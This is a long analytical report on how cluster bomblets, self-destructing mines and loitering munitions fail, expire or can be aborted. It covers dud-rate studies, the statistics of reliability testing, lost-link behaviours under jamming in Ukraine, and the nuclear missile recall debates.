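Israel Military Industries developed the M85 because older American bomblets often failed. According to Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines, many countries, including Norway, were persuaded to buy it by test results showing failure rates as low as 1%. British commanders who used the M85 in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. A military bomb disposal expert who worked there afterwards recalled finding two or three duds per shell and sometimes four, which would mean a failure rate of 4% to 8%.

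King and colleagues made a more careful count after Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah. Israel did not release its firing data, so they used empty casings, base units and other remnants to work out how many shells had landed. They confirmed 19 M85 strike sites and examined six in detail. At four of the six, a specially trained team searched the surface and then the soil to a depth of 20 centimetres. The researchers left out shells that had opened too low or not at all, because these shells are poor evidence of the bomblets' own reliability. They got firm results from three sites.

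| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | at most 4 | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

In total, about 392 bomblets left 42 duds, compared with about four at a 1% failure rate. The failure rate at the last site would have been 25% if the researchers had included the three shells that malfunctioned there.

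The eight shells were a small, non-random sample. Clearance organisations had listed these sites because they contained unexploded bomblets, so a shell that left none could not be included. At a true failure rate of 1%, about 61% of shells would leave none. But selection cannot explain the whole result, because at that rate only about one shell in 7,500 would leave five or more duds. Because of the selection, 10% may still be too high as an average for all the M85s fired in Lebanon, which the study was not designed to estimate. At another site, a different clearance organisation estimated a failure rate of 1.5% to 3% after a brief visit, though it expected a full search to find more duds.

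The manufacturer did not answer the researchers' enquiry about a sister model. Some people objected that nobody could calculate a failure rate without Israel's firing data, but the shell parts are a reasonable substitute for that data. Switzerland claimed that technical changes set its version apart, but King and colleagues thought the changes were too minor to affect most causes of failure. The British defence ministry combined a 2.3% failure rate from a 2005 trial with the 0.74% rate from its acceptance tests and reported an overall rate of 1.9%.

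A Norwegian trial in 2006 helps explain why testing had looked so much better. The testers fired 9,408 bomblets onto flat, hard gravel and found 104 duds, a rate of 1.11%. The impact fuze nearly always works on such ground, so only 35 bomblets tested the self-destruct device, which failed in nine of them. Without the device the failure rate would have been 1.38%, so the device contributed very little to the good overall result. Stronger propellant also makes the shell spin faster and puts more stress on the bomblets. The failure rate was 0.92% with the weaker of two charges and 1.47% with the stronger. Some Israeli guns can fire an even stronger charge.

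In Lebanon, about half the duds from shells that opened normally had armed fully, so both the impact fuze and the self-destruct device had failed. Some sources quoted a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06% for the M85, but this figure excluded unarmed duds. To test whether excluding them was reasonable, Norwegian researchers put unarmed duds from their trial in a cement mixer for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling, and about 19% exploded. In April 2007, a buried M85 killed a woman working in her garden in the Lebanese village of Aynata.

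The M85 still failed less often than the older American bomblets that Israel fired in the same war. King and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from the self-destruct device and how much from newer stock and better manufacture. Norwegian People's Aid re-released their study unchanged in September 2025, after Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

### Newer mines in Ukraine and Iran

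Russia's POM-3 anti-personnel mine reportedly destroys itself after a set time. According to ARES's *Russian POM-3 anti-personnel landmines documented in Ukraine* (2022), the mine detects ground vibrations and compares them with a stored catalogue to recognise human footsteps. It then throws an explosive charge into the air, which can kill or injure people within 16 metres (Human Rights Watch, 2022).

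In March 2022, deminers in the Kharkiv region found four POM-3s beside their dispenser. Human Rights Watch says the mines "failed to deploy correctly", so it is unclear whether their timers ever started. To calculate a failure rate, investigators would need to know how many POM-3s landed in an area and how many exploded on time, which is hard to establish during a war. Checking is also more dangerous than it was with the M85, because a deminer who walks up to a POM-3 with a failed timer may set it off without touching it.

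Some of the scattered mines that Russia has used in Ukraine had production markings from 2021, according to a June 2022 briefing by Human Rights Watch. Most of the hand-laid mines that the organization identified dated from the 1970s and 1980s. We can therefore learn little from early finds in the war about how the newer mines' timers will perform after decades in storage.

The 2026 war with Iran has drawn attention to scatterable mines at sea. *Iranian Launchers Struck By U.S.* (Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway, 2026) reported that Iranian launchers hit by American forces held mines designed to be delivered by rocket. The find shows that Iran had such mines, but not how reliably they self-destruct or self-deactivate.

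### How many trials a reliability claim needs

If a mine has exactly a one in 1,000 chance of failing to expire, the chance that *n* such mines all expire on time is 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% when *n* reaches 2,995. A tester who sees no failures in that many trials can therefore state with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000. Dividing three by the failure rate gives roughly the number of failure-free trials needed. Each failure during the test raises the number of trials needed, as these figures from King and colleagues show.

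| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 6 in 10,000 | 4,992 | 7,905 | 10,491 |

In 2020, Pentagon officials cited a failure rate of 6 in 1 million mines. Confirming that rate by trial would require testing about 500,000 mines without a failure. A rate that low probably depends on treating timer and battery failures as independent.

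Testing the backup directly is also slow. To show that the backup fails in less than 1% of the mines that need it, a tester must see the battery run out on time in all of 299 mines with failed timers. If 10% of timers fail, the tester needs about 3,000 mines to find those 299. The tester could deliberately disable 299 timers instead, but that would not reproduce a hidden defect that affects both the timer and the battery.

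The calculation also assumes that the test mines are a random sample of those an army will use, and that they are tested under the same conditions. Suppose 2% of production lots contain a bad detonator that makes a fifth of their mines fail, and all other lots are perfect. The overall failure rate is then 0.4%, four times the limit of one in 1,000. If the tester takes all 3,000 mines from one lot, the test has a 98% chance of missing the problem. If the tester takes 100 mines from each of 30 lots, the chance of missing it is still about 55%. Lots can vary a great deal in practice. In 1990, American testers found two lots of artillery submunitions in which more than 40% were duds, according to GAO.

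Ground conditions affect reliability as much as the production lot does. According to American field manuals, self-destructing mines are less reliable on sand, snow, vegetation, slopes and hard surfaces. The RAAM will not arm unless it comes to rest within 30 seconds of impact. More trials on dry gravel make the estimate for that surface more precise, but they do not show how the mines would perform in a swamp. Realistic tests are expensive and dangerous because someone has to dig the duds out of the mud afterwards. The effects of ageing are even harder to test. Leon Springer, who headed the US Army's fuze management office, told an expert meeting in 2007 that no test can adequately substitute for actual ageing.

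### What carries over to guided munitions

Guided munitions cost far more than mines, so makers can afford fewer live tests. King and colleagues thought statistically meaningful live-fire tests of sensor-fuzed submunitions would be prohibitively expensive. If a manufacturer tests a loitering munition's abort function in 20 flights and it works every time, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence only that the function fails less than 14% of the time. After 50 successful flights, that upper limit is still about 6%.

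A manufacturer can learn more from each guided munition than from each mine. It can fly a munition without a warhead, call off the dive, recover the aircraft and try again, whereas a mine's detonator works only once. Crews can run electronic checks before launch and leave a faulty munition on the ground. Engineers can also test the abort software in millions of simulated flights, though the results depend on how well the simulation matches the real aircraft and its surroundings.

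Software errors can make many munitions fail together, unlike independent faults in individual fuzes. If each of 100 fuzes has an independent 1% chance of failing, usually no more than a few will fail. But 100 munitions running the same program share its errors. Suppose that losing satellite navigation during a wave-off stops the program from counting down the loiter time. Every munition that loses navigation during a wave-off will then fail to enforce its time limit, and enemy jamming could cause this in many munitions on the same day. Test flights with working navigation would not reveal the error, however many were flown. A software update can also introduce new errors, so engineers need to repeat the relevant tests on the version that crews will launch.

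## How does a loitering munition expire or abort an attack?

A loitering munition has a firmer time limit than a mine because it has to stay in the air. It comes down when its battery or fuel runs out, after about 20 minutes for a small infantry model and about nine hours for the largest Israeli ones, and its warhead may still be live. Whether an operator can abort the attack before then depends on the design and on how far the attack has gone.

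### One flight from launch to impact

A small infantry munition like the Switchblade 300, made by the American company AeroVironment, runs on a battery and carries a camera and a radio link. Gas pressure pushes it out of a tube, and its wings and propeller unfold. The crew can cancel most easily just before launch, because a munition still in its tube doesn't need a place to come down.

In transit, the munition flies itself along a route the operator marked on a map. The operator can send it new waypoints to hold it short of the target area or turn it away. Over the target area, it circles while the operator searches the video for a target. The search ends when the operator picks one, gives up, or sees the battery running low.

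A Switchblade operator selects a target by tapping it on a tablet, according to AeroVironment's data sheet, *Switchblade 300 Block 20* (2025). If nobody taps, the munition keeps circling and does not attack. The radar-seeking Harpy instead goes ahead with its attack unless the radar signal stops.

A safety device arms the warhead between launch and impact so the fuze can set it off. Designers can tie arming to the launch, the distance flown or the operator's decision to attack. Arming late makes an early crash safer, because an unarmed warhead is less likely to explode.

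During the dive, onboard software keeps the munition pointed at the target while the operator watches the video feed. The operator can still break off the attack until the munition is too close to pull out. If the attack continues, the fuze detonates the warhead on contact or, on some models, just above the target. If the fuze fails, the munition lies on the ground as an armed dud, like a failed submunition.

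Bode and Watts identify four points of control for the operator of the camera-guided Harop, who chooses the area, can reroute the munition in flight, inspects the target before authorising the attack, and can abort the dive. A Harpy crew has no part in the attack after launch unless the munition has the datalink that Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed in the early 2000s.

### How a wave-off works

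A loitering munition can avoid hitting the ground after it begins an attack, unlike a guided bomb, which has no engine and must land somewhere inside a cone that narrows as it falls. AeroVironment's *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle*, a patent with filings dating back to 2009, describes a munition that leaves its dive, powers up its propeller and climbs back to its earlier height. It can return to a stored "commit point", where it began the dive, so that the operator soon has the target in view again. The patent covers a range of possible designs, and its figures are not measurements of any Switchblade. Seapower, an American naval magazine, reported in 2020 that the new, larger Switchblade 600 also had a patented wave-off feature.

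Either the operator or the onboard software can trigger the wave-off, which aborts the attack. The software compares successive video frames and triggers a wave-off if enough of the picture changes abruptly. AeroVironment's examples are a smoke screen and a helicopter flying between the munition and its target. This check helps when the munition has lost its target, but it is a poor safeguard for bystanders. A child walking up to a parked truck changes only a few pixels, far fewer than a nearby helicopter does, and may not trigger a wave-off.

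AeroVironment also suggests in the patent that an operator might start a dive just to get a better view. A small fixed camera may not show enough detail from the munition's circling height, so the operator sends it towards a person or a vehicle, looks, and breaks off. That could well prevent some mistakes. But if the operator is distracted during the dive, the munition hits whatever it is pointed at, whereas it would otherwise have kept circling. A lost link could have the same result, since some versions in the patent finish the attack on their own, while others break off.

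According to Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine*, the abort function is useful only if the person who launched the weapon is able and willing to watch its video until the end.

### Where the munition goes afterwards

After an aborted attack, most munitions go back to circling, which only postpones the decision about where they will end up. The climb drains the same battery as the search. AeroVironment estimates in the patent that a munition of one to two kilograms could keep diving and climbing back for about 10 to 30 minutes, while the area it can still reach shrinks.

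The operator can send the munition against another target or into empty ground. Crashing it in a field spares people near the original target, but may leave a live warhead for someone to find. Bode and Watts reproduce a photograph of the fragmentation warhead from a crashed Russian KUB, a small loitering munition.

Landing is the best outcome if the crew can safely recover the munition, as the maker of the Rogue 1 says its crews can. Popular Science reports that operators can also call off and recover a Switchblade, but *AeroVironment Switchblade*, a reference article last updated in January 2024, describes it as non-recoverable. The reference article is more convincing, because the rechargeable battery that Popular Science mentions as support could also be charged before a one-way flight.

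According to the same reference article, a Switchblade 300 that has found no target can destroy itself in flight when its battery is running out. This leaves less explosive on the ground, but it relies on a working detonator, as self-destruction in a mine does. The warhead throws its blast and pellets mostly forwards, so self-destruction in level flight over open country is much safer than in a dive towards a street.

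### How the designs compare

The endurance figures in this table are all claims by makers or vendors. They come from AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600*, IAI's *HAROP* (2025), Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* and, for the Switchblade 300, European Security & Defence.

| Munition | Advertised endurance | What can call off an attack | End of flight without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
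| Sensor-fuzed artillery submunition | Seconds of search | Nothing | Self-destruction, with a dying battery as backup |
| Switchblade 300 Block 20 | 20+ minutes | Operator | Self-destruction in flight, no recovery |
| Switchblade 600 | 40+ minutes | Operator | Probably as for the 300 |
| Rogue 1 | – | Operator | Disarming and recovery (maker's claim) |
| Harop | 9 hours | Operator | Not in IAI's brochure |
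| Harpy | Up to 9 hours | Loss of the radar signal | Not in IAI's brochure |
| Geran-2 (Russian Shahed-136) | Does not loiter | Possibly new coordinates sent in flight | Flies on to its coordinates |

Sensor-fuzed rounds have by far the shortest search. A submunition that starts scanning at 200 metres and falls at 40 metres a second, for example, has five seconds to find a vehicle. Nobody can abort the attack, but little can change in that time, and the gunners chose the area only shortly before. The risk therefore comes mainly from what was already in the area when they fired.

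The Geran-2 (Shahed-136) hardly belongs in the table. Bode and Watts left it out of their catalogue partly because analysts doubt that it is a loitering munition. They describe it as flying to fixed coordinates, so it cannot hit moving targets. Its crew knows where it should strike, so the main risk is that the coordinates are wrong or out of date.

The Harop and the Harpy can stay up longest, but IAI's current brochures do not explain what the weapons do if they find no target. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) calls the Harpy "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget" and lists no way for an operator to stop an attack. For people under the flight path, what either weapon does in its last minutes of fuel matters at least as much as its nine-hour endurance.

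### Endurance and the search window

The physical limit is endurance, which includes the flight to the target area. That flight can take most of the time available. AeroVironment gives the Switchblade 300 Block 20 a range of 30 kilometres with an extended-range antenna and a cruising speed of 101 km/h. A 30-kilometre flight at that speed takes about 18 minutes, so a munition with 20 minutes of endurance would have about two minutes left to search. A Switchblade 600 sent 40 kilometres would have about 17 of its 40 minutes left to search.

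The "20+" and "40+" minute figures are minimums, meant to tell buyers how long a munition can be relied on to fly. Working out when the danger ends requires the maximum, which makers have less reason to publish. AeroVironment also advertises a range of more than 90 kilometres for the Switchblade 600 when one control station hands it over to another. At its advertised cruising speed, that flight would take about 52 minutes, well over the advertised 40.

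The endurance limit also changes between versions. In 2020, Seapower reported an endurance of 15 minutes for the Switchblade 300, a quarter less than the figure for the newer Block 20. Launching a munition from an aircraft shifts the area it can reach but doesn't extend its battery life. Bode and Watts cite tests in which the American company Kratos launched a Switchblade from its Airwolf drone. Kratos said this extended the munition's range by "orders of magnitude".

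Commanders can set the search window, the software limit on when the munition may attack, to suit the mission. For instance, they can set it to end before a convoy of refugees is due on the road. They can also lengthen it, deliberately or by typing the wrong number, whereas nobody can extend the battery's life in flight. A safety case that relies on a 30-minute window therefore has to cover who can change the setting and whether the munition checks it.

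The window also needs an exact definition. Suppose it closes at 12:40 and the munition starts a 22-second dive at 12:39:50. If the software only forbids new dives after 12:40, the warhead will explode 12 seconds after the window closes. If the software also forbids continuing a dive after 12:40, the munition has to break off ten seconds into the dive. A munition that has found nothing by 12:40 may still have hours of fuel, so someone has to decide beforehand where it should go.

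### The last useful moment to abort

An operator who notices a mistake during the dive needs time to decide, the order needs time to arrive, and the munition needs time to pull up. Suppose the dive is 1,000 metres long and the munition flies at 160 km/h, which is about the top speed AeroVironment gives for the Switchblade 300. That is 44.4 metres a second, so the dive takes 22.5 seconds. Allow five seconds for the decision, one for the radio link and three for the pull-up:

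22.5 − (5 + 1 + 3) = 13.5 seconds

The operator has to notice a mistaken target within the first 13.5 seconds, while the munition is still at least 400 metres away. The picture keeps getting sharper after that, but if the operator can only tell at 300 metres that the "tank" is a school bus, it is too late to stop the munition from hitting the bus.

The three-second allowance for the pull-up is realistic. In its patent, AeroVironment puts the point of no return at about two to three seconds before impact. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A munition that pulls out of a vertical dive at constant speed *v*, with lift equal to *n* times its weight, loses a height of (*v*²/*g*) × ln(*n*/(*n* − 1)), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. With the patent's manoeuvring limits of 2 to 2.5 times gravity at the last point of abort, a munition diving at 160 km/h would lose about 103 to 140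 metres, the distance it dives in 2.3 to 3.1 seconds.

The time the operator needs to decide is much less certain. AeroVironment's patent allows a human operator 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. With 1.5 seconds instead of five, the operator could notice the mistake as late as 17 seconds into the dive. An allowance of 1.5 seconds may be fair for someone who sees a child run into the picture and has a thumb on the button, but it is optimistic for someone who has to work out whether the figure beside a truck is a soldier or the driver. A faster dive also leaves less time. AeroVironment's *2025 Product Catalog* (2025) lists a sprint speed of 185 km/h, apparently for the Switchblade 600, and at that speed the 13.5 seconds shrink to about 10.5.

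A 1,000-metre dive is also a generous assumption. AeroVironment says the Switchblade 300 flies below 500 feet (152 metres) and the 600 below 700 feet (213 metres), so only a very shallow dive would be that long. The next table assumes 30-degree dives from those heights, with the same speed and the same nine seconds of delay.

| Dive | Length of path | Time to impact | Latest moment to notice a mistake |
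|---|---|---|---|
| Long example | 1,000 m | 22.5 s | 13.5 s into the dive |
| From 213 m at 30 degrees | 427 m | 9.6 s | 0.6 s into the dive |
| From 152 m at 30 degrees | 305 m | 6.9 s | About 2 s before the dive starts |

A munition pulls out of a 30-degree dive more quickly than out of a vertical one, which might give the operator about two more seconds. In a dive from 152 metres, the operator would still have practically no time to abort unless they decided in much less than five seconds. On short dives, the important check therefore comes before the operator commits to the attack.

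Makers' descriptions of the abort function can suggest that it has no cutoff. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* quotes IAI's claim that operators keep control "up to the last moment, including cessation of attack at any stage". Seapower reported that Switchblade 600 operators can abort "at any time", but by AeroVironment's own account the abort function stops working two or three seconds before impact. The reference article on the Switchblade is more careful, saying that the operator can cancel until a few seconds before impact.

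People and vehicles keep moving after the operator's last chance to abort. In the nine seconds between that moment and impact, someone on foot covers about 13 metres and a car at 50 km/h covers 125. A road that looked empty at the last chance to abort may have a bus on it when the warhead explodes. The law of war obliges attackers to call off a strike that turns out to be aimed at civilians, but the operator can no longer do so in those nine seconds.

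### What Bode and Watts found in 2023

Bode and Watts studied whether four decades of automation in loitering munitions had weakened human control over individual attacks. They catalogued 24 types from ten countries, using makers' brochures, government statements, press reports and earlier surveys. They also examined how armies had used them in Libya, the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They focused on two kinds of control, limits on where and for how long a weapon operates and the operator's part in deciding to attack.

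All 24 types of loitering munition that Bode and Watts examined appeared to have some automatic navigation. Most makers advertised that a person approves each attack, and most types had an abort function. Yet at least eight, including both Switchblades and the Turkish Kargu-2, also appeared to have software for recognising targets or objects. Bode and Watts concluded that the munitions seemed to have a latent ability to find and strike targets without further human approval, even where the maker promised that a person would decide.

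They also found that the targets of loitering munitions had changed. The first ones targeted radars, which only armed forces are likely to switch on in a war zone. Of the 24 types in the catalogue, 14 could carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people, and makers advertised several for fighting in cities. An operator needs more time to tell a fighter from a resident in a crowded street than to recognise a radar, but a small munition flying low leaves less time to do so.

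Bode and Watts acknowledge that evidence is their study's weak point. They could not observe how crews use these weapons, and makers have reasons both to exaggerate autonomy and to play it down. STM, which makes the Kargu-2, advertised it in 2018 as an "autonomous" attack drone. In 2021 a UN panel alleged that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2s to attack fighters without needing a data link to an operator. STM then dropped the word "autonomous" and said that a human operator carries out every strike. The new wording does not show whether the software also changed. The findings are therefore good evidence of what makers were offering by April 2023 but much weaker evidence of what happened in combat.

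Bode and Watts recommended binding international rules that keep a person in direct control of each attack and limit the duration and area of autonomous munitions' operation. They also wanted states to keep machine learning out of targeting because it makes a weapon's behaviour harder to predict and explain.

### Lock-on and target recognition since 2023

With lock-on, a person picks an object in the video and software keeps the munition pointed at it, even if the object moves. With onboard target recognition, the software finds the object itself by comparing sensor data with a stored profile. Lock-on was already common when Bode and Watts wrote. AeroVironment had said that a Switchblade would follow a target its operator had marked, and the Polish Warmate had an automatic attack mode for targets the operator chose.

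Once a munition has locked on to a target, it continues the attack without further input, so the operator has to act to stop it. If a person is instead steering it by hand all the way down, the attack will probably miss when that person stops steering. Recognition software can also take over the choice of target, in which case an operator with an abort button can only veto that choice.

IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes the Mini Harpy, which the company announced in 2019, as capable of "automatic search and engagement" of stationary and moving targets "of all types". The munition has a camera as well as a radar seeker, so it can also attack things that give off no signal. IAI's product page lists both fully autonomous operation and operation with a person in the loop. The brochure also lists "abort and re-attack", so a buyer can apparently choose how much to leave to the software. IAI's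 wording does not establish how well the Mini Harpy distinguishes a military truck from a civilian one, or whether any army has used it without an operator.

Distinguishing military targets from civilian objects is harder with a camera than with the original Harpy's radar seeker, because trucks are common in civilian use and air-defence radars are not. The driver of a parked truck also cannot make the munition abort its attack by switching off a signal, as a radar crew can.

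AeroVironment has made it easier for the operator to keep watching the target. In its patent, the munition views the target through a side camera while it circles and switches to a front camera when it dives, which can make it hard for the operator to follow one vehicle among several. The Switchblade 300 Block 20 has a camera that pans from the front to the left, and AeroVironment advertises that the operator can keep the target identified from the circling flight into the attack. The operator should therefore have more time to notice a mistake during a short dive, although the munition still needs the same time to pull up.

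## When does an abort order fail to arrive, and could an enemy send one?

An operator needs a working radio link to call off an attack, and on the front in Ukraine that link often fails. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, describes several causes. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, and they use much larger transmitters to jam wide areas. Hills and buildings also block the signal, especially once a drone descends, and Ukrainian jammers interfere with Ukrainian drones. Even a working link can have a delay of two to three seconds, so the operator reacts to a scene that has already changed.

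A portable jammer on a tank cuts the link to an approaching drone only over the last 300 metres or so, which takes the drone 11 seconds at 100 km/h. An abort order is therefore likely to be blocked just when the target fills most of the operator's picture.

Designers have to decide in advance what the munition does when jamming cuts its link to the operator. If it stops its attack, anyone with a jammer can defend against it. If it carries on, jamming no longer protects the target, and it prevents the operator from calling off a mistaken attack. For example, an ambulance crew near the front might well carry a jammer to keep drones away. If an operator locks a drone onto the ambulance and only then sees the red cross, the crew's jammer blocks the abort order that would have saved them.

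### What a munition can do when the link fails

Each possible lost-link behaviour costs the user something, and most of them leave a risk for other people.

| Lost-link behaviour | Cost to the user | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Circle until contact returns | Steady jamming can hold the munition there until its battery runs out | It may come down with a live warhead |
| Return or fly to a safe place | The attack fails, and the munition needs a reliable position to find its way | A navigation error may bring a live warhead down in the wrong place |
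| Crash or self-destruct | The user loses the munition and the attack | It explodes or leaves a dud wherever the link failed |
| Hold course through the jamming | It may overshoot the target or hit an obstacle | It flies on with nobody able to steer it |
| Finish the attack on the chosen target | The user cannot save the munition for a better target | Nobody can stop a mistaken attack |
| Search for a target and attack it | The user does not know what it will hit, which could be friendly troops | Nobody has approved the target |

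American policy has required designers of semi-autonomous weapons to rule out the behaviour in the last row. The others are all defensible in some circumstances. For example, the VGI-9, which drone makers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used Ukrainian targeting systems, can hold a drone on course. When interference builds up, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that fixes the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it has passed through the interference.

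A designer can also make the behaviour depend on when the link fails. A munition that loses contact before its operator has approved a target could circle for five minutes and then go to a safe place, while one that loses contact after approval could finish the attack. This is a reasonable compromise, because a person has approved every target. But if the operator discovers a mistake after approving the attack and the link has failed, they can't stop it, which is what an abort function is meant to let them do.

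### How jamming changed the drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces have strong reasons to let their drones continue an attack under jamming. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Taking the midpoint of each range, that cuts the average number of drones needed for one hit from almost seven to between one and two. The percentages are rough, and part of the improvement comes from better steering, but an army that programmed its drones to abort under jamming would still lose many of its hits.

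The usual solution is *terminal guidance*, in which the pilot flies the drone to within sight of a target and lock-on guides it the rest of the way. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes such an attack near the occupied village of Borysivka. Jamming had defeated another pilot's two attempts with ordinary drones. A pilot with the call sign Lipa then tried with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. He and his navigator checked the target building against a map and released the drone. It lost contact on the way down but still hit the building's wall.

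Two people had picked the building, so the Bumblebee did not act as an autonomous weapon in that attack. But if they had seen a civilian in the doorway after the signal disappeared, they could not have called off the strike.

The distance a drone can fly on its own has also grown. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, makes a module called Underdog. Early versions could lock on to a target from 400 metres away, and by summer 2025 it could do so from 2,000 metres. At 100 km/h, that extends the final flight from 14 seconds to 72, long enough for a person to walk about 100 metres. The pilot may also be choosing the target from five times as far away, where it looks much smaller on the screen.

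Software can make the pilot's choice of target even less exact. In Pavlov and Hunder's Reuters report *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot called Mex recalled hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, which he said would have been impossible without such guidance. He said his system has learned to recognise motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he marks a car from two or three kilometres away, the system adjusts the mark to fit it. This helps when there is one car on an empty road, but if two cars are side by side, the system could move the mark to the wrong one.

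A munition can keep its abort function during terminal guidance. Suppose a pilot locks on from 2,000 metres, 72 seconds before impact, and the target's jammer has a range of 300 metres. If the guidance module still accepts commands, the pilot can call off the attack during the first 61 seconds and loses control only for the last 11. Under wide-area jamming, the pilot may lose control for all 72 seconds.

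These modules are spreading quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it contracted for that year, according to CSIS. By the end of 2025 NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 Underdogs. One competing module costs about $100 and guides a drone over its last 400 to 500 metres, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that terminal guidance reached short-range quadcopters on a large scale in 2025 and larger fixed-wing drones in 2026. Since spring 2026 the fixed-wing drones have been hitting supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Axe's newsletter, Trench Art, traces the idea to mid-2023, when developers began working on software to take over if a drone lost its command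 signal.

Russia has moved the same way. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington think tank, reported that Russian developers had started serial production of the Tyuvik, which they describe as a light attack drone that can strike without further help once an operator has determined the target.

Not every army unit has gave up the link, though.

The New York Times found that drones under full human control were still far more common at the end of 2025, and New Geopolitics' *Ukraine's DefTech at the End of 2025* (2025) called terminal guidance "unevenly fielded". Many units had switched to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and the pilot's commands and gives jammers no signal to block. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that these make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable lets the pilot abort as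 well as attack, so it avoids the dilemma while it stays intact.

But a cable doesn't help a drone searching for trucks 100 miles behind the front. There, the operator's information about the target area may be old, the picture is likely to be poor, and civilian traffic may use the same roads. An abort link would be most valuable on these flights, yet developers are building these drones to work without one.

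Ukraine says that a human must make any decision to strike. A drone with terminal guidance can satisfy that rule even if nobody can reverse the decision a second later. Some developers want software to choose the target too. Experts believe that an attack in July caused the first Russian-inflicted deaths without a human in the loop, according to a New York Times report relayed by Semafor (*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, 2026). McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will push aside human judgements about proportionality and civilians (*Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, 2026). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026).

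### Noticing a mistake, believing it and acting

Even with a perfect link, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, believe it and send the order in time. If each of these steps succeeds 80% of the time, the operator stops about half of the mistaken attacks (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If the link also works only 70% of the time, the share falls to 36%. These percentages are invented, but they show how an abort function can fail to stop most mistaken attacks even when no single step is seriously weak.

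The hardest step for a crew may be accepting that it has made a mistake. The crew at Borysivka had a report from a surveillance drone, had checked the map and had agreed on the building. A crew with such good reasons to trust its choice would have to give more weight to an odd shape in a shaky picture. Aborting might also waste the only drone to get through in three attempts.

Operators can learn from experience to ignore their doubts. Suppose one attack in 50 has the wrong target, and the operator sees something suspicious in 80% of the mistaken attacks and 10% of the correct ones. Only about 14% of the suspicions are justified. An operator who aborts at every suspicion will call off about six correct attacks for each mistaken one, and commanders will probably notice.

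The New York Times watched a NORDA test pilot, Janusz, twice lock an unarmed drone onto a moving car and take back control just before impact. This shows that an override can work very late in an attack. But Janusz knew beforehand that he would have to break off, while an operator attacking an enemy vehicle expects to hit it. Janusz was also flying only one drone, in daylight and with a good signal.

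Supervising several munitions makes this worse. If ten munitions begin the 22.5-second dive from the earlier example together, and the radio link takes one second and the pull-up three, every abort order has to leave within 18.5 seconds. An operator who needs five seconds to judge each picture can check three of the ten, and the other seven explode without a final check. With a radio delay of three seconds, the deadline falls to 16.5 seconds, and the operator can still check three.

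Bode and Watts warned that human control over such weapons may be "more nominal than meaningful". Training could help, but CSIS reports that soldiers now learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. They can probably learn to lock onto a target in that time, but it is doubtful that they can also learn to recognize when the lock may be wrong.

### Bombers that turned back and missiles that could not

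Nuclear planners had to choose a lost-link behaviour decades earlier. From the late 1950s, the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) could send its bombers towards the Soviet Union on a warning that might prove false. Under a procedure called positive control, the crews flew to a set point outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received a coded order to go on, so they would also turn back if communications failed.

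The Soviets could in principle have stopped a real attack by jamming that order. SAC accepted this risk because a broken radio could have started a nuclear war under the opposite rule, where bombers attacked unless recalled. A bomber that turned back could also land, refuel and fly again.

A ballistic missile cannot turn back, but its owner could fit it with explosives that destroy it on command. Test missiles usually carried these explosives in case they flew off course. The US Strategic Air Command (SAC) refused to put them on operational missiles because it feared that the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in flight, according to the writer Eric Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*. SAC's General Power argued that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would give knowledgeable agents a way to "dud" the weapon.

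The United States relied instead on controls that apply before launch. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, describes one called the permissive action link. This lock keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. It prevents a thief from using the weapon but cannot stop a missile after launch.

### Frankel's case for destroying missiles after launch

The physicist Sherman Frankel thought this left a dangerous gap, because a country could not stop its own missile after an accidental or unauthorised launch. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 to make every effort to render harmless or destroy any weapon of theirs involved in a nuclear accident. Nearly twenty years later, the United States had fielded no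 means of doing so with a missile in flight. Frankel searched archives and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of the idea.

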